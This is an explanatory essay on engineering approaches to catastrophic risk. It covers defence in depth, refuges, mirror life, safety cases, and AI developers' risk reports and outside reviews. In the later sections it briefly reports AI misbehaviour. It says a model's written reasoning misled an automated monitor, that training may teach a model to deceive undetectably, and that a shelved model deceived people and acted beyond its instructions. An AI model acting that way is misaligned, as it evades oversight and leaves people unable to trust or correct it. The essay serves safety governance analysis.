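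A former ExxonMobil engineer applies this reasoning to AI in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The engineer doubts that anyone could contain a hostile superintelligence, and so favours not building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. The engineer also uses the idea of residual risk, the risk that remains after all the protective measures, and guesses that an international ban would cut the risk of extinction by a factor of ten to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of ten. Together, these measures would reduce a 5% risk, one of the survey medians the engineer uses for illustration, to between 0.005% and 0.05%. No data support these factors, but stating them lets critics ask what each measure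 is supposed to achieve.

### Redundancy, diversity, margins and failing safe

When engineers cannot remove a hazard, they try to build protection that still works when something goes wrong. The simplest way is redundancy, or having more than one of something essential. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine. The Svalbard seed vault in the Arctic stores duplicate seeds from collections around the world, and in 2015 it returned some to a research centre that had lost access to its collection in Aleppo during the Syrian civil war.

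Duplicates can share a fault, as with the backup generators described earlier, so engineers also use diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways. The Airbus A320 has flight-control computers from two manufacturers, with different processors and software. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers worked on several types of vaccine at once. An Australian team abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positives in HIV tests, but vaccines that worked differently did not have this problem.

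A safety margin is the difference between what a system can withstand and what people expect it to face. Lift cables can hold several times the weight of a full lift. Food reserves are a margin against a failed harvest, and a country with a year's grain in store has more time to adapt than one with a month's. However, a margin may be too small if people underestimate the load, as when a country stores a year's grain and crops fail for five years.

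A system fails safe if a breakdown leaves it in a harmless state. In a train's air brakes, pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off, so a leak stops the train. Modern American nuclear weapons contain "weak links", parts meant to fail in a fire before the heat can damage the devices that block detonation. Fail-safe design works only if a harmless state exists. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and shutting down an AI system becomes dangerous once hospitals or power grids depend on it. Governments also disagree about what counts as safe. A nuclear force that cannot fire after losing contact with its leaders is safer against accidents, but the Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter so that it could still retaliate in that situation.

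Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (AISES) recommends safe design principles for AI. Two of them limit what any one person or program can do. Under "least privilege", an AI agent that needs to read a company's files does not also get permission to delete them. Under "separation of duties", the agent that writes a piece of code cannot also approve it. Hendrycks argues that safety engineering can reduce catastrophic risks even though developers cannot predict exactly how these risks will arise. For example, limiting permissions reduces the harm whether the cause is a bug, a criminal or a badly trained model.

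### Three layers of defence against extinction

Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that harm requires all of them to fail. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers between humanity and extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover. The probability of extinction from a given hazard is then:

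*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the probability that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* is the probability that humanity never recovers if it becomes global. Suppose that over a century these are 10%, 20% and 5%:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

As in any chain of steps, halving one of the three probabilities halves the total, here to 0.05%. Cutting *c* from 10% to 5% therefore lowers the total as much as cutting *e* from 5% to 2.5%, although the first cut is twice as large in percentage points. Taking one percentage point off just one of the probabilities lowers the total to 0.09% for *c*, 0.095% for *g* and 0.08% for *e*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability people could halve the most times with the money available.

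When a layer of protection is almost certain to fail, halving its chance of failure is often hard. For example, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, so spending on response would achieve little, and it makes more sense to pay for deflection and food supplies. Where every layer has a reasonable chance of working, it is usually better to spend on all three, because the cheapest improvements to each layer run out. Suppose the first billion dollars spent on any layer halves its chance of failing, and the second cuts what remains by a fifth. Spending two billion on one layer would reduce the total risk from 0.1% to 0.04%, but spending a billion on each of two layers would reduce it to 0.025%. With a very small budget, it may still be best to spend everything on one layer.

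These calculations cover only extinction. Someone who also cares about smaller catastrophes has a reason to spend more on prevention, because helping survivors recover does nothing for people who have already died.

### When one cause weakens every layer

As with the three-step cyberattack described earlier, multiplying the layers' average failure rates can badly understate the risk if the layers tend to fail together.

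Suppose the major powers are in severe conflict 20% of the time. During a conflict, laboratories are less careful, governments do not share warnings, and survivors get less help.

| | Prevention fails | Response fails | Resilience fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe conflict (20% of the time) | 30% | 60% | 20% | 3.6% |
| Otherwise (80% of the time) | 5% | 10% | 1.25% | 0.006% |
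| Average | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.73% |

The averages for the three layers are the same as before, but the total risk is about 0.73%, about seven times the 0.1% that comes from multiplying those averages. About 99% of the risk arises during conflicts, so halving the time spent in conflict would nearly halve the total, even without improvements to laboratories or shelters.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors. One catastrophe can also be a risk factor for the next. In 1977, a terrorist attack at another airport diverted flights to Tenerife, where the congestion blocked the usual taxiway. Aircraft had to taxi along the runway that others were using for take-off, and two airliners collided there in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A war or pandemic could similarly remove protection against a second disaster.

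### Reducing vulnerability without knowing the hazard

Disaster researchers often express risk as a product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Exposure is who or what the hazard could affect, and vulnerability is how badly it would affect them. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. The next month, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed roughly 500 people. Haiti was more exposed, because its earthquake struck near the crowded capital, and more vulnerable, because Chile had enforced strict building standards for decades.

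Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas brought this distinction to existential risk in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argued that researchers had concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected the weaknesses that could turn an ordinary shock, or a slow decline, into a catastrophe. That year, Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed classifying global risks by the critical systems they would damage, how the damage would spread, and why efforts to prevent or limit it might fail. They listed 45 critical natural, technological and social systems.

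Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask instead how a disaster would get past each of their three layers. Four of their examples show that different hazards can require the same defence.

| Catastrophe | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it could reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Natural event | The first impact does global damage | Dust in the air stops crops growing |
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | Accident | A few decisions release enormous force | Smoke in the air stops crops growing |
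| Engineered pandemic | Deliberate attack | The disease spreads from person to person | People carry it wherever they go |
| AI that kills people to protect its aims | Nobody foresaw the danger | One advance makes it far more powerful | The AI tries to reach everyone |

A food supply that can do without normal sunlight would help after an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, even though these disasters start in completely different ways. It would also help if the sky darkened for some reason nobody has thought of.

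This kind of protection cannot replace work on particular hazards. Natural and engineered pandemics might spread in the same way, but preventing them requires different policies. Reducing one vulnerability can also increase another. International trade protects a country from its own bad harvests, but depending on imports makes it more vulnerable if harvests fail everywhere.

### Refuges and food without sunlight

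A refuge is a place where a small group could survive a disaster that killed nearly everyone else. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. Permanent occupation matters because a slow-spreading disease might infect people before they knew to take shelter. The researcher Nick Beckstead doubts that new refuges would add much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some of the same protection.

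The evidence that isolation works comes from ordinary pandemics. In 1918, American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship dock, lost about a fifth of its population. But isolation is hard to maintain in places that need supplies. For example, COVID-19 reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020.

Making a refuge self-sufficient is even harder. In 1991, eight people began a two-year stay sealed inside Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse complex in Arizona. The oxygen level fell from 21% to about 14%, and the operators had to pump in more oxygen. Not every hazard requires an airtight refuge, but the occupants would eventually have to leave, grow food and rebuild without outside help.

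Beckstead's objection is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that after a global catastrophe there is a 5% chance that nobody recovers, and that a refuge would prevent this in one case in five. In the other four, the hazard would reach the refuge too, or its occupants would fail to rebuild. The refuge would cut *e* from 5% to 4%, and the total in the first example from 0.1% to 0.08%. This reduction could be very valuable if the refuge is cheap, but the one-in-five figure is an assumption that researchers cannot test against past disasters.

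Emergency food could help more people. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, if smoke blocked sunlight and countries stopped trading food. Researchers disagree about the amount of smoke. A 2018 Los Alamos simulation of a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, found that much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed. But reduced sunlight can ruin harvests, as it did after the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which caused crop failures in Europe and North America the following year.

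David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have proposed ways to feed everyone after such a disaster, including growing mushrooms on dead trees, making sugar from plant fibre, and feeding natural gas to bacteria that people can eat. Companies already grow bacteria on natural gas for animal feed, and Germany made sugar from wood during the Second World War. Seaweed needs some light, but much less than most crops, and it grows quickly. In one simulation of the aftermath of a nuclear war, seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months, although much of the seaweed would have to be used for animal feed and fuel because it contains so much iodine.

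Timing is the main difficulty. The world's grain stocks would last three or four months at normal rates of use, and perhaps twice as long if people rationed food and ate the grain now fed to livestock. If new food factories took two years to build, most people would starve before they opened. Pilot plants, stored designs and agreements to keep trading could shorten the gap, and cost far less than storing years of food for 8 billion people. There is good evidence that several of these foods can be made, but much weaker evidence that governments could expand production quickly enough during a global emergency.

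### Mirror life: removing a hazard before it exists

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made any, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that it could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. The hazard should therefore never arise if people never build mirror life.

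Immune systems, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, rely heavily on the shapes of molecules to recognise bacteria, and might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and crops, and spread through the environment. A lack of usable nutrients might limit them, since most nutrients in nature would have the wrong handedness. But BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) notes that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can also live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that some bacteria need little more than carbon dioxide and other simple chemicals.

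A 1992 letter to the journal *Science* warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" (quoted by Smith (2025) in *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop). Hardly anyone acted on the warning, and the European Union, the United States and China funded projects aimed at mirror life, some as recently as 2019. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had previously pursued mirror bacteria, published a detailed warning in *Science*. They favored avoiding the hazard over relying on barriers to contain it, and argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

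The three-layer model of prevention, response and resilience helps to explain the focus on preventing the creation of mirror bacteria. Response would probably be weak, because most antibiotics depend on the handedness of molecules and no vaccine exists. WHO thinks it should be possible to develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but extremely difficult to do so in time and probably impossible to protect every affected species. Resilience would also be weak if crops and ecosystems failed together. Prevention appears to sacrifice unusually little. The main proposed use of mirror bacteria, and their only clear benefit, is to manufacture mirror molecules for medicines. These molecules last longer in the body, but chemists can already make them more safely without the bacteria.

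Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. When governments began discussing international control of nuclear weapons in January 1946, the United States had already used them on two cities, and other countries wanted the same power. Mirror bacteria do not exist, and appear to offer no comparable advantage. Scientists expect that creating them would take ten years or more, but Cuéllar and colleagues say a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that time, so they want funders to refuse to support the work.

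David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics should still work, that chemists could make mirror versions of others, and that drug-resistant natural pathogens are probably a greater threat. David Relman, a microbiologist who helped to write the 2024 warning, points to children born with certain immune defects. These children die young even with antibiotics and other treatment, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. The comparison is indirect, because the children face microbes well adapted to the human body, which mirror bacteria might not be. But even someone who thought Perrin was 90% likely to be right would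 still see a 10% chance of catastrophe, for very little benefit.

The warning has had wide support. Germany's biological safety committee reviewed the analysis in 2025 and agreed with its main findings. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while UKRI, the British research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. The newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* reports that in 2026 the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for national and international rules, and that the British government committed to working on the risk. The Carnegie Endowment's page *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group it has convened to recommend where the limits should be. No research group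 is known to be trying to create mirror life.

Scientists find it harder to agree on the research that could lead to a mirror organism. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The next big step might be a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. Some scientists think nobody should build one, while others want to use it to make medicines. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company working on mirror proteins, argues that the limit should be well short of a living organism, because if it were set just before the final step, even a small breach would put the world at risk. Such a limit would apply a safety margin to research. Proposals include using the Biological Weapons Convention to ban work on mirror cells, and limiting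 the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell.

In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) say that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The same month, British researchers proposed the first test for detecting it. Fluorescent probes would make a sample give off light that twists one way for ordinary life and the other way for mirror life (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*). The researchers have not tried it yet, but they can start with ordinary cells, so nobody has to create mirror life to develop the test.

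Few other hazards would be as easy to give up as mirror bacteria. Companies and governments expect enormous benefits from advanced AI, and more than one of them is building it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can argue that less capable AI would provide most of those benefits, much as mirror molecules provide most of the benefits expected from mirror bacteria. But that claim is far more contentious for AI, and a ban would require people to stop very profitable work that is already under way.

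### Opponents who look for the gap

Engineers usually calculate how often a barrier fails by chance, but an attacker chooses where and when to test it. Suppose a building has 100 doors, and each has a 1% chance of being unlocked on a given night. A person who tries one door at random gets in 1% of the time, while a burglar who tries them all gets in 63% of the time. A second barrier also helps less than the failure rates suggest if an attacker can study both and find a weakness they share.

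An AI system that can plan and adapt may be closer to the burglar than to a broken pump, even if it is only pursuing an assigned task. Its own output can also weaken a safeguard, as when Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled an automated monitor. Training can also turn an evident failure into a hidden one. The engineer writing for MIRI illustrates the distinction with a flat tyre on a moving car, which is evident, and a flat spare in the boot, which is hidden. If developers catch a model deceiving people in a test and train it to pass that test, they may teach it honesty, or they may teach it to deceive in ways the test cannot detect.

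Limits that do not depend on recognising an attack tend to be more robust against such opponents. For example, even a very persuasive AI agent cannot delete files through an account that has no permission to delete them, though it may find another account. Testers can also hire people or use other AI systems to attack all the defences together rather than each one separately.

### When protection encourages risk

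People may respond to protection by taking more risks. In a 1980s trial of Munich taxis, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, apparently because drivers with the brakes drove more aggressively. Flood barriers encourage building on low ground, so when a barrier fails, the damage is greater. This effect does not always occur, and it usually offsets only part of the benefit. Seat belts, for example, clearly save lives, even if they change how people drive.

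Whether protection against a catastrophic hazard encourages risk-taking depends on who is protected and who takes the risk. A shelter for a few thousand people seems unlikely to make a government more willing to fight a nuclear war, but a defence that leaders expected to protect most of their own population might. Similarly, drugs against mirror bacteria could save lives in an outbreak but also make creating the bacteria look acceptable. If a measure halves the chance that response fails but doubles the chance that someone starts the catastrophe, the product of the two probabilities does not change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left such interactions between layers out of their calculations, and give the example of traffic restrictions in a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment.

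### Defences that nobody can fully test

Engineers can test a hospital's backup generators by cutting the power for a few minutes, but no one can run a full test of the world's emergency food plans for a loss of sunlight. Organisers can still test parts of a plan by running a pilot factory, sealing volunteers in a shelter for a year, or asking officials to practise sharing food in a simulated famine. These tests can expose a broken pump or an agreement that nobody understands, but people may behave very differently in a real famine, when their own families are hungry.

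Equipment for rare emergencies can also decay unnoticed. In March 2020, California's governor said 170 ventilators sent to Los Angeles from the American national stockpile did not work. Mechanics repaired them within days, because they had electricity, spare parts and a road to the repair shop. After a global catastrophe, survivors might have none of these, so a refuge or food factory needs to be tested regularly without its normal suppliers.

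## Safety cases and developers' risk reports

The operator of a dangerous system usually knows more about its safeguards than outsiders do. Regulators in several industries therefore require operators to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments about their most capable models.

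### What a safety case contains

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this oil platform is safe enough to operate", and the context in which the claim should hold, such as the size of the crew and the worst expected storm. It also contains evidence, such as test results and inspection records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Without the argument, a reader can't tell whether the tests covered what matters.

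Requiring a safety case also moves the burden of proof to the operator, who has to convince the regulator that a plant is safe before starting work. If the law only lists the equipment a plant must have, an inspector has to find a breach before stopping work, so a plant might run for years even though nobody can establish that it's safe.

Britain developed this approach after a series of major accidents. A reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led to a licensing system for nuclear sites. In 1974, an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people, and rules made ten years later required the most hazardous chemical sites to submit written safety reports. In July 1988, 167 people died on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, after the night shift restarted a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. A government inspector had visited the platform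 the month before without noticing how badly the crew's system for tracking such work was failing. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for all offshore installations. Under the rules that followed in 1992, a platform may operate in British waters only if the regulator has accepted its safety case.

### The Nimrod review

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when leaking fuel touched a very hot air duct. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years.

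Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", yet presented the work as complete. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and so missed the best opportunity to find the design flaws that destroyed the aircraft.

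Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, sees this as a weakness of the method itself, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter, have the people who knew the aircraft write them, and call them "risk cases". An AI company has even more reason than BAE Systems to want its product judged safe, because its revenue depends on releasing the model.

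### An example for an AI model

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that it runs on its own servers, and it can filter what users ask. The company claims that a year of public use won't significantly raise the chance of a deliberately caused pandemic, and it offers two arguments for this.

| Argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't give a novice much useful help | In a randomised trial, novices with the model did no better at laboratory tasks than novices with only a search engine | The testers failed to bring out the model's full ability |
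| Filters would block anyone who asked for such help | Hired attackers spent 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous instructions and failed | Some users can reach the model without going through the filters |

Either argument would be enough to support the claim, so it loses its support only if both are wrong. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But both pieces of evidence could mislead for the same reason, for instance because real attackers are more skilled than the people in the tests. If a shared flaw like this accounts for half the doubt about each argument, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 5%. If somebody steals the model and runs it elsewhere, the context no longer holds, so the second argument fails.

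### Proposals for AI safety cases

Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several ways to argue that a model is safe in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that it could cause one but can be trusted not to. If people can no longer assess a model themselves, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust as advisers. As models improve, developers will have to move from arguing inability to making arguments that are harder to check.

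In most of the early worked examples, the argument is that the model is unable to cause the harm in question. Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024) published a template for cyberattacks, in which a developer lists the ways a model could help attackers, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took a similar approach to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They tested whether models could get around oversight unnoticed and reason about their own situation, and argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

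Such arguments work only as long as models fail the tests. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it could no longer rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Clymer and other colleagues (2025) show how a developer could argue for such safeguards. The developer would measure how much effort hired attackers need to get past them, then estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. This estimate is the weakest part of the argument, because hardly anyone knows how persistent such people are.

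Later work has tried to measure the doubt that even a good argument leaves. As in the collider papers, small doubts add up over many steps. A developer who is 99% sure of each of 20 independent claims should be only 82% sure of them all. Steve Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on their confidence in a cyber inability argument. They found the numbers hard to justify, but the attempt helped to improve the argument. They also propose ranking the doubts so that developers investigate the most important ones first. For some estimates they used a Delphi panel of AI models, which makes the estimates easy to repeat but doesn't show that they are right.

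Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that safety cases can't replace risk models. A safety case defends a particular claim, so it doesn't have to list every route to disaster or estimate the likelihood and severity of each. They want developers to build quantitative risk models first and use the results as evidence in safety cases. They also object that published estimates mostly measure what an AI model can do, which is a source of risk rather than the risk itself. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and what defenses are in place.

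### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports have much in common with safety cases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report on the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. They judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February and a second edition in August.

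One of the threats is misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic had described in an earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. If a company or government relies on a model to write critical code, for example, the model could use its access to manipulate decisions or plant security flaws. It might do so because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake at a bad moment.

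In the August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic divides its argument about this threat into eight numbered claims. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support it:

| Evidence | How likely Anthropic thinks it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
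| Experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
| A review of how it trained these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

Combining these lines of evidence into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they are at least partly independent. But a model that hides its aims well might pass its tests, and experience with earlier models would be misleading if those models had also hidden their aims. Anthropic lists related limitations of the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale. It also had Claude review the assessment, a questionable choice because the argument is about whether Claude can be trusted.

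According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised its February verdict on known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the classifiers meant to catch requests about biological weapons had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors, affecting about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic didn't know this when it reached its February verdict. As with the Nimrod, the argument described a system safer than the real one, though in this case the company found the error and published it.

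The third subject is automated research and development (R&D), in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. If this made progress much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before safeguards for them. Anthropic rated the risk as low in August, but with less confidence than before. The models were scoring so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

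### What METR disputed

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had already criticised the February report's section on automated R&D. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too crudely worded to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated any important field. Such evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

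METR had much more information for its review of the August report. Over 11 weeks, Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed in mid-July was low. It disputed how Anthropic had described the company's progress, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

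The dispute was about a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

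METR's own estimate was also uncertain. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The analysis of benchmark scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumed difficulty of the tasks. With a range this wide, nobody could show that the company was below a threshold of twice the earlier rate. A developer that bears the burden of proof should presumably then act as though it had crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its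 threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

A safety assessment is only useful if it can lead a developer to withhold a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for further instructions.

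These faults matter more in a model meant to work alone. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the model's main improvement over its predecessor was supposed to be handling tasks without human help. A person who reads only a summary at the end, instead of approving every step, may not learn of an unauthorised action unless the model reports it.

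OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is fairly good evidence that its tests affect its decisions. It doesn't show that OpenAI's safety standard is high enough, or that the tests would have caught a model that deceived people more skilfully. Jain also said that OpenAI wants models to be safe when used inside the company as well as by the public. Even if a release is cancelled, staff may still use the model, and it can do harm from inside the company.

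### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require developers to assess catastrophic risks from AI, or soon will. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

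| Rules | What developers must assess | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risks they identify | The EU's AI Office, in a report on each model |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, including from models that only the company's staff use | The public, and a state emergency office for internal use |
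| RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk, on terms similar to California's | The public and a new state office |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

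Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as this threshold requires. A low threshold is useful because it covers smaller disasters that might precede a larger one, but a company could comply without considering whether an incident might become global. The definition also leaves out gradual harm, because it requires a single incident. Faster AI research is not on the list, so a developer would have to consider it only if it could cause one of the listed incidents.

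None of these laws and codes prescribes a method. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that SB 53 leaves the details largely to developers. The RAISE Act does the same. A fixed method might soon be out of date, and experts don't agree on one. But if companies pick their own methods, their ratings of "low" risk can't be compared. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk were written for systems with narrow purposes, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

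### Who should see the evidence

Critics object that AI developers judge their own products and choose which evidence to publish. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because oil companies also write their own safety cases. The operator knows the system best, and writing the case should force it to think about what could go wrong. The important difference is the offshore regulator's power to reject the case before the platform starts work. Neither California's law nor New York's makes a release depend on the state's approval.

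Outside reviewers fill part of the gap, but the developer largely sets their terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The terms in November were better, because METR could at least disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that they did, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

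Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the material was also commercially sensitive. Anthropic's reason is convenient for the company, but it has some merit, because if the danger is that AI progress outruns safeguards, publishing ways to speed up progress would increase it. Full disclosure could also discourage honesty. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to reveal, and a company that expects only punishment for such candour may stop looking for its mistakes.

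These are good reasons to keep evidence from rivals, but much weaker reasons to keep it from a regulator bound to secrecy. Nuclear inspectors routinely read security plans that the public never sees. A regulator might leak the evidence or lack the staff to understand it, but both problems are easier to fix than the public having to trust the company's summary. Signatories of the EU Code already agree to give the AI Office their model reports without most redactions. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. California lets developers choose what to redact, but requires them to explain the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years, so investigators could at least read it after an accident.

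## Deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable

A regulator who could read all of a developer's evidence would still need to decide how much risk to allow. California's SB 53 defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but sets no probability at which a company has to stop. Older industries have numerical limits on risk, but regulators designed them for accidents that kill from one person to a few thousand.

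### Limits on individual and societal risk

A limit on individual risk caps one person's yearly chance of dying because of an activity. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says this risk should not exceed one in 1,000 for a worker or one in 10,000 for a member of the public. HSE regards a yearly risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

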